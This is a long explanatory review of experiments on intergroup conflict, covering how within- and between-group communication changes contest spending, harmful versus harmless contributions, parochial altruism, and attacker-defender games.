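When both groups could chat, spending rose by 80% and gains fell by almost half. Players coordinated better, as the amount they spent above their group's minimum, which gained them nothing, fell from 2.9 francs to 1.3. But they also agreed to compete harder, which raised the minimum by 10.6 francs.

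### How better teamwork makes both groups poorer

Suppose that each group competes with 8 francs, close to what the silent groups did. The odds are even, so each player can expect to win 30 francs and gains 22. If the members of one group can agree on a common amount *x*, each of them gains

60 × *x* / (*x* + 8) − *x*.

Each member's gain is highest, at 24 francs, when *x* is about 14, which cuts their opponents' gain to about 14. If the opponents can also agree on an amount, both groups adjust their spending until each spends 15. The odds are then even, as they were at 8 francs, but each player gains only 15. When members cannot talk, one cautious member is enough to keep a group's spending down.

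The groups that could chat while their opponents could not came close to this calculation. Their best reply to the 8.9 francs they faced was about 14.2, and they spent 13.6. When both groups could chat, however, they spent too much. Each group's best reply to the 18.9 francs it faced was about 14.8, but it spent 18.9. By these formulas, the excess cost each opponent about 3.6 francs but each member of the overspending group only about 0.4, so the group had little financial reason to notice that it was overspending.

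Talk has a similar effect in a contest for a prize that benefits everyone on the winning side. In *Communication in intergroup conflicts*, Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori (2012) compared repeated contests with no communication, communication only within groups, and communication both within and between groups. Groups spent significantly more when they could talk only among themselves than when they could not talk. This left the two groups poorer overall, because persuading free riders to contribute adds to wasteful spending, as punishment did in Nottingham. Such persuasion can be useful where effort is productive. Cason and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Matthias Sutter and Christina Strassmair in which talk within teams raised both effort and earnings.

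*Let's (not) escalate this! Leadership and communication in a group contest* (2026) reports that, overall, giving groups a leader did not reduce overspending.

### Voting for the channel

Cason and colleagues also let 72 players vote on whether to allow chat within their own group. The first vote came after ten rounds without chat and applied to the next ten, and a single vote against kept a group's channel closed. Sixty-five players voted in favour, which opened the channel in 17 of the 24 groups. In a second vote ten rounds later, 68 players voted in favour and 20 groups could chat.

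By the second vote, most players had experienced both conditions. Average gains were 16.4 francs in rounds without chat and 8.9 when both groups chatted. Yet only one of the 17 groups that had chatted gave up chatting. That group had raised its spending from about 9 francs to 28 but won only 40% of the rounds against opponents who spent 22.

Nobody could vote to silence both groups at once. Cason and colleagues compare the decision whether to talk to a prisoner's dilemma, because both groups would earn more if neither could talk, but in theory a group never earns less by talking, whatever its opponents do. The actual earnings fit the first claim better than the second. Against opponents who could chat, groups that could chat gained 9.9 francs per player and silent groups gained 12.0. In the sessions with votes, the figures were 8.9 and 11.7. The difference between 9.9 and 12.0 could easily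 be due to chance, but there is no sign that talking raised a group's earnings when its opponents were also talking.

Players may have cared more about not losing to the other group. A silent group facing a talking one finished 10.7 francs per player behind, while two talking groups finished level. Cason and colleagues suggest this motive, along with the pleasure of winning, attachment to the group and a liking for conversation. The last is easy to explain, since chatting was free and players otherwise had to sit in silence.

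### What teammates write to each other

Two people independently sorted the chats into 16 categories. In 76% to 92% of the chats, depending on the condition, teammates reached an agreement, and in 30% to 40% they discussed keeping their previous strategy. They also looked back at the previous round and tried to work out what the other group would do. In two of the four conditions, players spent significantly less after reasoning from the other group's point of view.

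When both groups could chat, 33% of the chats included calls to spend more to win, and 23% included calls to spend less. One player wrote, "we might earn 10 francs less, but we can increase chances of winning". Cason and colleagues think the larger number of competitive messages helps explain why groups that could chat spent so much.

The paper's own estimates suggest that calls for higher spending explain only a little of talking groups' extra spending. A call to spend more went with an increase of about 5.7 francs per player, and a call to spend less with a decrease of about 10.5. Multiplying each figure by how often such messages appeared gives +1.9 and −2.4 francs, which roughly cancel out. For groups that had voted to chat, the same calculation gives a net increase of about 2 francs. Both net effects are far below the 9 francs by which talking groups outspent silent ones. The calculation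 is rough, partly because the estimates control for the group's spending in the previous round and so miss some of any gradual build-up. Still, being able to agree on an amount and trust teammates to spend it probably mattered more than calls for higher spending.

Competitive messages may also reflect what people already wanted rather than change their minds. Bruner, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Thinking in Contests*, had 188 students compete in two-person teams for a prize of 8 tokens per member. Selfish players would bid 2. Each student suggested a bid and wrote a message explaining it before seeing their partner's message. Students who stressed winning and ignored the cost suggested higher bids, and this was the strongest consistent predictor of overbidding. But the same students had also bid more in an earlier contest that they played alone, where no teammate could have influenced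 them.

Talking can make a team more cautious. Bruner and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Sheremeta and Zhang in which pairs could chat before agreeing on a bid. The pairs bid less than individuals did, and their bids varied less. Partners who make a joint bid can't free ride on each other, so talking can only affect what they think the bid should be.

Members of a large group can also use talk to decide who should not contribute. Zhang (2016), in *Communication in Asymmetric Group Competition over Public Goods*, studied groups of unequal size whose winners shared a prize equally. Without communication, the larger group coordinated so badly that it won only half the time, and talk improved its coordination. In the chats analyzed in *Essays on the effects of communication on group decision making*, the large group did best when its members named specific people to sit out and rotated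 the role.

### When opponents can talk

Communication reduced spending, rather than raising it, when the groups could also message each other. *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games* reports less destructive competition and higher earnings when the two groups could communicate with each other. In Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori's contest, groups that could talk both internally and with their opponents spent less than groups that could not talk at all. They avoided conflict by taking turns winning. With the Purdue payoffs, two groups that alternated and spent only a token amount would gain almost 30 francs per player per round, three times what they gained when players could talk only within their own group.

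Talks between opponents do not always work. Bornstein and Gilula had pairs of three-person teams play either the assurance game, in which fear drives the conflict, or the game of chicken, in which greed does. Teammates discussed the game among themselves, met with the other team, and talked privately again. Each player then decided individually whether to contribute to the team's fight.

After these talks, every team in the assurance game held back completely, which was the best outcome for everyone. *The effect of between-group communication on conflict resolution* (Bornstein and Gilula, 2002) reports that 78% of players in the chicken game still contributed. If one team in every pair had given in, the rate would have been only 50%. If the members of each team all acted alike, both teams fought in at least 56% of the pairs, although that is the outcome each side most wants to avoid.

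The payoffs used earlier to illustrate the two games show why a promise of peace works in one and fails in the other. Let *p* be the probability, in a team's estimation, that its opponents will compete. In the assurance game, holding back earns 14 shekels per member against a peaceful team and 5 against a competing one, while competing earns 12 and 9. Competing is therefore the better choice only if

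12(1 − *p*) + 9*p* > 14(1 − *p*) + 5*p*,

which is true when *p* is above one third. A believable promise lowers *p*, and once it is low enough, the team that hears the promise wants to hold back too. The promise could still be a lie, because even a team that plans to fight would rather face a peaceful opponent. But a team that expects peace has no reason to plan a fight.

In the chicken game, competing earns 18 shekels against a peaceful team and 2 against a competing one, while holding back still earns 14 and 5. Competing is now the better choice when *p*, the probability that the other team competes, is below 4/7 (about 57%). A team that believes its opponents' promise not to compete therefore has more reason to compete.

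Talking only among themselves gives teams that fear their opponents no assurance about what those opponents will do. In *The Effects of Within-Group Communication on Group Decision and Individual Choice* (Bornstein, Mingelgrin and Rutte, 1996), three-person teams played assurance and chicken games in which players could talk only to their own teammates, if at all. The vast majority of teams chose to compete in both games, and almost all members followed their team's decision, though the reasons they gave in discussion differed between the games. In assurance games, teams mostly competed when they could not meet their opponents and never competed when they could, although this comparison is between two separate experiments.

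Greed alone cannot explain why talks failed in the chicken game, because breaking an agreement was also tempting in the repeated contests. With the Purdue payoffs, players gain an average of 30 francs if both groups spend nothing, but members of a group that secretly agrees to spend 1 franc each would gain 59. But the other group could retaliate in the next round, so breaking the agreement could cost more than it gained. Some of Goren and Bornstein's teams reached peace in this way over 60 rounds without speaking to their opponents. Bornstein and Gilula's players made only one decision after the talks, so the other group had no chance to retaliate. Talks between rivals can therefore reduce waste where the payoffs or the prospect of retaliation give each side a reason to keep its word, while talks within each group may just help its members fight harder.

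## Helping one's own group or harming the other

In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, a contribution both helps teammates and hurts opponents, so it does not show which effect the contributor wants. *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) separated the two effects by giving players a way to help teammates without affecting the other group.

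### A harmless way to contribute

In one game, two groups of three play against each other. Each player receives ten tokens and can keep them, for two units each, or put any of them into two pools. A token in the harmless pool earns one unit for each member of the player's own group, including the player. A token in the harmful pool does the same and also takes one unit from each opponent. The player loses one unit per token contributed to either pool, so harming the opponents costs nothing extra.

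The older game offered only the harmful pool. To see why it could not reveal people's motives, one can describe each player by two weights, as Mäs and Dijkstra do. Let *t* be how much a player values a unit earned by a teammate, compared with a unit of their own, and *r* how much they value a unit earned by a rival. A negative *r* means that the player is pleased when rivals lose money. In the older game, a contributed token costs the player one unit, gives one unit to each of two teammates and takes one from each of three rivals. Contributing is therefore worthwhile if

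2*t* − 3*r* > 1.

Very different people can make the same choice under this rule, as four invented players show:

| Player | *t* | *r* | Older game | Game with both pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 0.7 | 0.1 | Contributes | Uses the harmless pool |
| Hostile | 0 | −0.4 | Contributes | Uses the harmful pool |
| Considerate | 0.7 | 0.2 | Keeps the tokens | Uses the harmless pool |
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | Keeps the tokens | Keeps the tokens |

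In the older game, players may contribute either to help their own group or to harm the rival group, and they may keep their tokens either out of selfishness or to avoid harming the rivals. When both pools are available, only hostile players contribute to the pool that harms the rivals, and only selfish players keep their tokens.

*“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) reports that players in the 2008 experiment contributed about 30% to the harmful pool when it was the only one, but about 6% when they could choose a harmless pool instead. Total contributions rose when the harmless pool was available, which suggests that some people who keep their money in the older game do so to spare the other group. Since harm was free, even a slight dislike of the opponents would have been enough reason to choose the harmful pool, and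 a few players may have chosen it by mistake.

Letting teammates talk beforehand increased contributions to the harmless pool but not to the harmful one. In Goren and Bornstein's experiment, where people could help their own group only by harming the other, talk had more than doubled harmful contributions. The comparison suggests that talk mainly makes people more willing to help their group, and that whether this harms the other group depends on the options available.

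Weisel and Böhm also describe a repeated version in which some groups had only the harmful pool for the first several rounds. Even after this history of conflict, players made little use of the harmful pool once they had a harmless alternative.

### Could players have hidden their hostility?

Mäs and Dijkstra object that a hostile person might avoid the harmful pool because choosing it looks bad. When a harmless pool is also available, people can't claim they used the harmful one just to help teammates, as they can in most real conflicts.

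An experiment at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands let players harm another group with the excuse that they were helping their own. Players in groups of three received ten points per round and could contribute to a fund that the experimenters doubled. Each contributed point also took 1.5 points from the other group in the "Conflict" condition and gave it 1.5 points in the "Harmony" condition. People who wanted to hurt their opponents should have contributed more in Conflict than in Harmony.

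They contributed less, an average of 5.5 points in Conflict and 6.3 in Harmony. Like conditional cooperators in a game without a rival group, players in Conflict gave more when they expected their teammates to give more, about 0.9 points for each extra point expected. Their expectations of the other group had no detectable effect.

In a second experiment, players who could send short messages to their teammates contributed 89% of their points to the conflict, again with no sign that they wanted to harm the other group. Mäs and Dijkstra tested whether messages worked by making people feel guilty about letting teammates down and found no support for this. An exploratory analysis suggested instead that players contributed more because teammates encouraged and thanked them, which took the senders almost no effort.

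The comparison between Conflict and Harmony measures an average, so a hostile minority could go unnoticed if enough other players wanted to spare the opponents. The players were also strangers whom the experimenters had divided into groups at random, so they may have had no reason to dislike each other.

### Football fans and party supporters

Weisel and Böhm tested the harmless and harmful pools with people who already had rivals, recruiting 395 fans of four German football clubs and 1,550 students who supported one of four mainstream parties. Participants decided online whether to keep 40 euros or give it up so that each of the three members of their own group received 20 euros. The harmful option also took 20 euros from each member of the other group. Only a few randomly chosen participants received real payments.

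Other participants played a new version in which one option helped only their own group and another gave the same amount to both groups. Helping the other group cost nothing extra, so contributors who helped only their own group were turning down a chance to benefit both.

As in the laboratory, more people contributed when they did not have to harm anyone. When they had a choice of pools, 83% of the fans and 68% of the students contributed, compared with 58% and 36% when they had only the harmful one.

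The next table converts the paper's regression estimates into approximate shares of contributors. People who kept their money are left out.

| Opponents | Harmed them despite a harmless option | Declined to help them for free |
|---|---|---|
| Fans of the same club | 33% | 13% |
| Fans of a club with no special rivalry | 22% | 37% |
| Fans of the club's traditional rival | 33% | 67% |
| Supporters of the same party | 11% | 15% |
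| Supporters of a usual coalition partner | 11% | 29% |
| Supporters of a party from the opposing camp | 17% | 33% |
| Supporters of the far-right NPD | 49% | 85% |

Football fans harmed others far more often than laboratory players did, but they were as likely to harm fans of their own club as fans of its traditional rival. Hatred of the rival club therefore can't explain most of this harm. Some fans may have wanted to beat any opponent, and others may have misunderstood the options. The estimates for fans are imprecise because each combination of game and opponent had only about 44 people.

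The results were different for the National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD), which Weisel and Böhm included because supporters of the mainstream parties saw it as morally opposed to them. About half of those who contributed chose to harm NPD supporters. Indifference might explain this near-even split between the two pools, but it can't explain why 85% declined to help NPD supporters.

People were much more willing to withhold help from the other group than to harm it. Weisel and Böhm count both as hostility, which is reasonable in a game where helping is free. Outside such a game, people may decline to help outsiders because they would have to give something up, and *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* warns against equating a lack of cooperation with competition. Someone who refuses to help may also just want their own group to finish ahead.

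A comparison with neutral outsiders can show whether people treat rivals worse than other strangers. *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups* reports such an experiment with two opposed political camps, the Reds and the Yellows. Both gave the most money to their own side, less to neutral people, and the least to their opponents. Artificial groups favoured their own members but did not treat the other group worse than neutral people. Experiments with artificial groups may therefore understate the hostility between groups with a history of conflict, although the Reds and Yellows only gave their opponents less money and did not take any away.

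The same person may also behave differently depending on which opportunity comes first. In *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* (Weisel, 2015), 144 students at the Hebrew University, in artificial groups, played both the harm and help versions of the game. Those who harmed the other group in one version tended to deny it help in the other, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.72 depending on the order. This supports the view that the two choices express a similar motive.

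Students who first had a chance to help the other group paid significantly less into the harmful pool afterwards. This reduction came from students who had scored as generous towards strangers. Having a chance to do harm first did not affect how much students later helped. Students who said they cared about their group were more inclined to harm the other one, but only when the harm game came first. People can therefore be attached to their group without wanting to harm another, and a small change in the situation can determine whether attachment comes with a desire to harm.

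### Are generous people more hostile?

Under the parochial altruism hypothesis, the people who do most for others should also be the most willing to fight. In *Parochial altruism in inter-group conflicts*, Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) tested this with 128 students in Barcelona.

Each student first played a prisoner's dilemma with one other person, saying whether they would cooperate if the other person did and if the other person did not. About half would cooperate, nearly all of them only if the other person did too, and 47% would never cooperate. The students then competed in teams of four in a lottery contest like the one in Nottingham, except that the winning team divided a fixed prize of 2,000 points.

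Abbink and colleagues compared spending with what three kinds of teams would spend:

- A team of selfish members would spend 125 points, because each member stands to win only 500.
- A team whose members maximised their joint earnings would spend 500.
- A team that maximised the gap between its own earnings and its rival's would spend 1,000, because a win would then count twice, as its own gain and as the rival's loss.

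Without punishment, teams spent about 1,000 points at the start and about 500 by the end. With punishment, they spent more than 1,000 on average, so the two teams together spent more than the prize was worth. Students who had cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma spent more on the contest than those who had not. This difference was statistically significant without punishment (*p* = 0.035). It was about as large with punishment, but not significant (*p* = 0.144).

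Abbink and colleagues conclude that only a combination of generosity and hostility fits these results. Selfish players would not have spent so much, and players hostile to everyone would not have cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Players also punished teammates for spending too little when the team was already spending more than was good for it. Abbink and colleagues argue that a wish to harm the other team must have been part of the reason.

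In *An experiment on individual 'parochial altruism'* (2015), Corr, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues reply that the contest prize is a public good for the team. People who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma also contribute to public goods, so they would spend more on a contest even if they felt nothing towards the other team.

This reply does not rebut the punishment argument, but that argument assumes that punishers knew their team was spending too much, when they may only have wanted everyone to pay a fair share. The overspending is not proof of hostility either, since individuals overspend too.

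Corr and colleagues also describe a 2010 experiment by Carsten De Dreu that avoids the problem by offering both a harmless and a harmful fund. Generous people gave more than selfish people to the harmless fund but no more to the harmful one.

In an experiment at the University of East Anglia, 48 people were divided into a red and a blue group and played a public goods game and a trust game in pairs. In the public goods game, they contributed 40% of their money when paired with someone from their own group and 26% when paired with someone from the other group. Another 62 people, who had no groups, also contributed 26%, so the bias came from treating insiders better, not from treating outsiders worse.

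People who gave more to insiders did not favour them over outsiders by a significantly larger proportion. With only 48 participants, the study cannot rule out a link between individual altruism and parochialism, though Corr and colleagues take the result as evidence against one. All three of their estimates are in the direction of a link. In the public goods game, a person who gives insiders everything is estimated to be about 18 percentage points more biased than one who gives them a fifth, but the true difference could be zero. The study also cannot show whether anyone wanted to harm outsiders, because it measured how much people gave them.

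### Measuring the two traits separately

When people are asked how much of their own money they would give to insiders and to outsiders, a selfish person gives nothing to either and therefore looks unbiased. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using two tasks. In one, participants divided money between themselves and another person, usually an insider. In the other, they divided it between an insider and an outsider, with nothing at stake for themselves.

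Among 193 fans of the rival football clubs Dortmund and Schalke, those who were more altruistic and those who favoured their own group more both paid more into a pool that harmed the other group when it was the only pool available. Among 425 American Democrats and Republicans who also had a harmless pool, both traits again predicted harmful contributions, but together with age and gender they explained only about 4% of the variation in these contributions. Altruistic people with little bias towards their own group tended to choose the harmless pool.

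These results support part of the hypothesis, since people who have both traits are the most willing to fight. But none of the samples showed the positive link between altruism and bias that one would expect from the hypothesis. In the German and American samples, more altruistic people were on average *less* biased towards insiders, with correlations between about 0.4 and 0.6, though the similarity of the two tasks may have strengthened this relationship. It was absent among 111 Nyangatom men in Ethiopia, whose communities have violent conflicts with their neighbours.

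Outright hostility was also rare. Across all five studies, at most 6% of the measurements fell into the most hostile category, which Böhm and colleagues call "strongly parochial".

There is some evidence of unprovoked harm. Rusch and colleagues describe an experiment by Cacault and colleagues in which players harmed a group that could not harm them back, so self-defence cannot explain their choice, and they could have helped their own group just as much without doing harm. But across most of these experiments, people harm opponents mainly when doing so helps their own side, and most stop when they have a harmless way to help. The review *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* also concludes that attachment to insiders is the stronger motive overall, though it notes that people sometimes take pleasure in a rival group's misfortunes.

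Evidence for a general wish to harm outsiders is weaker, and hostility seems to depend on who the outsiders are. Böhm and colleagues asked 236 Americans about five pairs of groups, including Christians and Muslims, and people who eat meat and people who don't. The same people favoured insiders slightly more in the pairing where they saw the most conflict than in the one where they saw the least, but their altruism did not change measurably. This doesn't fit Choi and Bowles's evolutionary model, in which a person is either parochial towards all other groups or tolerant of them all.

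## Attackers and defenders

People who have no wish to harm another group may still fight it to protect their own. In the team games and lottery contests described so far, both sides could usually gain by winning and suffer by losing, so the same contribution could serve as attack or defence. De Dreu, Gross and colleagues (2016), in *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*, separated these motives with an attacker-defender contest, in which one group can gain only by taking from another that can only protect what it has.

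### One round of the contest

Three attackers play as a group against three defenders. Each player receives 20 units and decides how many to put into their group's pool. Players do not get their contributions back. If the attackers' pool is larger than the defenders', the attackers take everything the defenders kept and share it equally. Otherwise, all six players keep whatever they did not contribute.

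Suppose the attackers contribute 12, 8 and 4 units, 24 in total, and the defenders contribute 7 each, 21 in total. The attackers win the 39 units that the defenders kept, or 13 each. The attacker who contributed 12 units finishes with 21, the one who contributed 8 finishes with 25, and the one who contributed only 4 finishes with 29.

If one defender had contributed 10 units instead of 7, the pools would have tied at 24. The attackers would have finished with 8, 12 and 16 units. The defenders would have finished with 13, 13 and 10, which is 36 more in total than they got by losing.

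The six players start with 120 units between them and finish with 75 if the attack succeeds or 72 if it fails. A successful attack moves money between the groups but creates none, so the players together lose what they put into the two pools. They would earn the most if nobody contributed.

Free riding is more tempting for attackers than for defenders, because attackers still have the units they kept if their attack fails, whereas defenders lose the units they kept if their defence fails.

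### Why neither side can settle on an amount

Treating each group as a single player shows why the contest has no stable outcome. If the defenders spend nothing, an attack that costs 1 unit takes all 60 of their units, so they do better to spend 1 unit and tie. The attackers then do better to spend 2, and both sides keep raising their spending until the defenders reach 30. A successful attack would then cost at least 31 units and win only 30, so the attackers do better to stop. With no attack to fend off, the defenders do better to spend nothing, which makes an attack worthwhile again.

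Defenders always want to match the attackers, while attackers want to strike when the defenders are weak and stay out when they are strong. De Dreu and Gross (2019), in *Revisiting the form and function of conflict*, describe this as a cross between two games discussed earlier. Defenders have the preferences of players in the assurance game, and attackers those of players in the game of chicken.

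In the only equilibrium, both sides are unpredictable. In a simplified version with one attacker and one defender, the defender always earns 1 point by defending, while not defending earns 2 points if no attack comes and 0 if one does. If the attacker attacks with probability *q*, not defending earns 2(1 − *q*) on average, which matches the 1 point from defending when *q* is one half. The attacker earns 1 point by staying out, 2 by attacking an undefended target and 0 by attacking a defended one, so by the same reasoning the defender defends half the time. The attacker then wins in a quarter of the rounds.

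### What attackers and defenders did

De Dreu and colleagues ran two experiments at the University of Amsterdam with 276 people, who formed 46 pairs of groups. Each pair played five rounds of the basic contest and five rounds with an added rule. The researchers kept words such as "attack" and "defence" out of the instructions.

In the basic rounds, attackers contributed about 7.7 of their 20 units on average and defenders about 10.6. Attackers won 22.5% of the time, compared with a theoretical prediction of about 32%. They finished with an average of 15.3 units in the first experiment and 13.5 in the second, less than the 20 they were guaranteed for contributing nothing. Defenders finished with 7.6 and 6.7.

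De Dreu and colleagues write that attackers contributed less than selfish players would have. They seem to have compared an individual average with a group total, because the probabilities they list imply only about 3.4 units per attacker and 3.3 per defender. If each group acted as one player, the predictions would be 5.4 and 7.3. Both sides overspent by either standard, as people also do in lottery contests.

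Attackers were also less coordinated than defenders. Their contributions varied more within each group, and more attackers contributed nothing. To address these problems, the first experiment added a rule that let players pay 1 unit to take 3 from a teammate. In the second, teammates decided one after another, in random order, and saw each earlier choice. The first player could set an example but had no authority over the others.

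| | Without → with punishment | Deciding together → in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who contributed nothing | 23% → 13% | 31% → 23% |
| Attacks that succeeded | About 24%, no detectable change | 20% → 35% |
| Average earnings of an attacker | 15.3 → 14.2 | 13.5 → 14.8 |
| Average earnings of a defender | 7.6 → 7.1 | 6.7 → 5.7 |

The earnings in the middle column exclude the cost of punishment. Attackers mainly punished teammates who had contributed little. Punishment raised attackers' contributions, but they won no more often. Deciding in turn had no detectable effect on average contributions, but attackers won almost twice as often. Neither rule clearly changed how much defenders contributed.

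A hypothetical example shows how coordination can matter more than total spending. Suppose the defenders put 32 units into their pool every round, close to their actual average. Attackers who put in 23 units every round never win. If they instead alternate between 0 and 46 units, they spend the same amount and win every second round. But all three attackers have to know in which rounds to contribute, and they can learn this from a visible first move.

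De Dreu and colleagues conclude that attacks fail because attackers coordinate badly, not because they lack motivation. Their evidence for poor coordination is stronger than their evidence against low motivation. Better-coordinated attackers won more often, though the correlation was only 0.30. The larger pool wins by definition, so attackers' lower contributions must partly explain their losses. A visible first move may also have increased motivation, since fewer attackers gave nothing when there was one.

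Attackers do not always hold back either. In an experiment reported in *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*, attackers again contributed less than defenders on average, but their contributions rose from 7.8 to 11.0 units when the money they kept might be destroyed. According to the paper's predictions, the lower value of keeping money explains more than half of the increase by itself.

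### Shared danger and organised attack

People defend more readily than they attack. De Dreu and Gross argue that this is because a failed defence ruins every member of the group, whether or not they contributed. This shared danger leads defenders to cooperate without much organisation. Attackers do not face it, so they need something else to hold them together, such as leaders, punishments or war rituals.

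After the last round of the punishment experiment, players rated how strongly they identified with their group. Defenders identified more strongly than attackers, especially when their opponents had spent more on attacking (a correlation of 0.62). Players who identified more had contributed more if they were defenders but less if they were attackers, perhaps because attackers distanced themselves from groups that spent heavily and kept losing. Identification was measured with one question, after play had ended, in 24 pairs of groups, so the data cannot show whether it caused people to contribute.

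De Dreu and Gross published their argument with commentaries by other researchers, several of whom doubted that defenders have such an advantage. De Dreu and Gross attribute defenders' greater effort partly to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. One commentator, the economist Subhasish Chowdhury, points out that defending is also the safe choice in the simplified game, so cautious people would choose it even if they weren't loss averse. However, he also reports that his own experiments, which took attitudes to risk into account, still found signs of loss aversion.

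Agner Fog objects that defenders have a free-rider problem too. Theirs is worse than the attackers' only if each defender gives up more by fighting, relative to his share of the group's potential loss, than each attacker does relative to his share of the potential gain. In his view, danger makes people want strong leaders, who then reward the brave and punish deserters, so defence also relies on organisation. Dashalini Katna and Bobby Cheon add that some attackers, such as suicide bombers, identify intensely with their group. These objections cast doubt on a general rule that defenders are united and attackers are not, but they don't contradict the Amsterdam results.

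Joachim Hüffmeier and Jens Mazei cite experiments with a prisoner's dilemma that had a third option, withdrawing, which protected a group without exploiting the other. In games played once, groups competed at least as often as they withdrew, which shows that groups can be quite willing to attack. But each group made one joint choice, so its members couldn't free ride. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how hard it is to organise an attack when people decide separately.

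Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed on how often attackers succeed. De Dreu and Gross report that states seeking to change the status quo got their way in only about 25% of nearly 1,500 disputes with states defending it, and that fewer than 40% of hostile takeover bids succeeded. William Buckner and Luke Glowacki reply that raiders in small-scale societies usually do well because they choose the time and place and strike by surprise. Of 238 deadly incidents in 44 South American societies, an attacker died in only five. Attacking was therefore fairly safe, but records of deaths leave out raids that failed without killing anyone.

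Catherine Hafer offers another reason why attackers might usually lose. Defenders have often won their territory in an earlier fight, and attackers have often lost one, so defenders tend to be stronger or to value the territory more. This could help explain the record of disputes between states, but not the results in Amsterdam, where attackers were chosen at random.

### Threat without the power to strike back

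Defenders in the Amsterdam contest had a reason to contribute, because their contributions could block an attack. Weisel and Zultan ran an asymmetric game in Jena that tests whether a threat raises contributions even when contributing offers no protection. Only one of the two groups could harm the other. Members of the threatened group had the same costs and benefits from contributing as in the game without a rival, and they could neither prevent the harm nor retaliate.

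Weisel and Zultan used the same two presentations as in their other games. The table gives the share of people who contributed, with those games included for comparison.

| Situation of the group | Harm presented as affecting the group | Harm presented as affecting individuals |
|---|---|---|
| No harm possible | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Both groups can harm each other | 41.7% | 22.2% |
| Can suffer harm but not cause it | 60.4% | 26.3% |
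| Can cause harm but not suffer it | 37.5% | 43.9% |

A threat that seemed to be aimed at the group raised contributions by 22 percentage points. The power to harm another group had no such effect. People in groups that could harm each other contributed less than people in a group that was only threatened, which Weisel and Zultan take as evidence against retaliation as a motive. The difference also fits their suggestion that some people hold back to avoid hurting outsiders.

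When the threat seemed aimed at separate individuals, people in the threatened group contributed less than people in the game without a rival. This difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level, but the difference between the two presentations of the same threat is much clearer. Each percentage comes from about 50 to 60 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

The finding also limits what can be concluded from the experiments with harmless and harmful pools. Weisel and Zultan note that those experiments always described the effects on individuals, so nobody had tested whether people would still avoid the harmful pool if they saw their whole group as under attack.

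### Staying to fight or leaving

In the contests described so far, defenders could refuse to contribute but could not escape. Buckner and Glowacki point out that people caught in an ambush often run, and a defender who runs leaves teammates with less help against the attack. *Prosocial preferences can escalate intergroup conflicts by countering selfish motivations to leave* reports three preregistered experiments, with 602 participants in total, in which defenders could stay and fight or leave.

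People were more likely to abandon their group when leaving cost less, and those who disliked risk left more often. People with prosocial preferences, who give weight to what others earn, were more likely to stay, as were people whose teammates could not leave. Some who stayed still relied on their teammates to do part of the fighting.

When defenders stayed, the conflict grew and cost more. Many of those who stayed apparently wanted to help teammates who would otherwise have faced the attack alone. As far as these results show, they were not especially hostile to the attackers. Loyalty can therefore make a conflict more wasteful even if no defender wants to hurt anyone. Whether the defenders would have been better off leaving depends on what they would lose by leaving, which in a real conflict might include a home or a country.

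### Fighting compatriots and foreigners

*The nasty neighbor effect in humans* tested whether people fight outsiders harder than insiders, as they might if they defend their group because they favour insiders. 12,863 people in 51 countries took part in an attacker-defender contest between two individuals. Each participant had 10 units and made separate attack and defence decisions against a compatriot, people from 25 other countries and a stranger of unknown nationality.

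Participants spent slightly more against compatriots than against foreigners, by about 0.35 units in attack and 0.28 in defence. This was the opposite of the preregistered prediction. People were no more likely to enter a conflict with a compatriot, but they spent more once they did. They also spent more against people from nearby countries than from distant ones.

A second study, with 552 people in Kenya, included Luo and Kikuyu participants, whose communities have a history of violence. People spent more on defence against members of their own community, regardless of the past conflict. The difference in attack spending was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Two British samples again showed more aggressive attacks on compatriots. Participants in one of these samples also played a trust game, in which they trusted compatriots more than foreigners. A population that favours insiders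 when sharing can therefore still compete harder with them when there is something to take. The paper links the extra competition to a sense that resources are scarce within one's own group.

This is good evidence against the idea that people fight harder whenever an opponent is foreign. It does not show how hard they would fight for a group, because each participant played alone, with no teammates to protect, and nationality was only a label for the opponent. In Jena, a threat to their own group changed how people behaved, and these contests had no such threat.

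### When both sides think they are defending

Participants in these experiments are assigned to attack or defend, but in real conflicts both sides often claim to be defending themselves. Talbot Andrews and colleagues, in another commentary on De Dreu and Gross, argue that leaders describe attacks as defence because defence unites people. They cite the Bush administration, which justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq with false claims about nuclear weapons and links to Al Qaeda. De Dreu and Gross describe how SS members disguised as Poles staged an attack at Gleiwitz in 1939, which allowed Hitler to present the invasion of Poland as a response.

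People may also believe such claims sincerely. Nir Halevy's commentary cites research, including a study of the nuclear arms race in the 1980s, in which people saw their own side as playing the assurance game and their opponents as playing chicken. Each side thinks that it would disarm if it were safe and that the other would take advantage.

No experiment in this literature has put two groups in an attacker-defender contest and led both to believe that they were the defenders. As a rough guess, both would spend like defenders, which in the Amsterdam contest would raise the total from about 55 of the players' 120 units to about 64. That guess may be too high. In Jena, the groups that could harm each other contributed much less than the group that was only threatened, although they were under threat too. People seem to hold back when they know that their contributions do harm. This restraint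 might disappear if leaders persuade them that their weapons are purely defensive, but that is also an inference.

Misjudging the other side's motives could also start a fight. De Dreu and Gross argue that defenders tend to see hostile intentions where there are none and may strike first to protect themselves. The other side then retaliates, which seems to confirm the original fear. Earlier experiments have studied pre-emptive strikes, but not in a contest where each group sees itself as the defender.

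Such a conflict may still be easier to resolve than one in which a side really wants to take something. If both groups have the preferences of the assurance game, talks can produce complete restraint, as they did in Bornstein and Gilula's experiment. But those teams knew their opponents' payoffs from the rules. Two groups that each believe the other is playing chicken lack that knowledge, so each may dismiss an honest promise as a trick.

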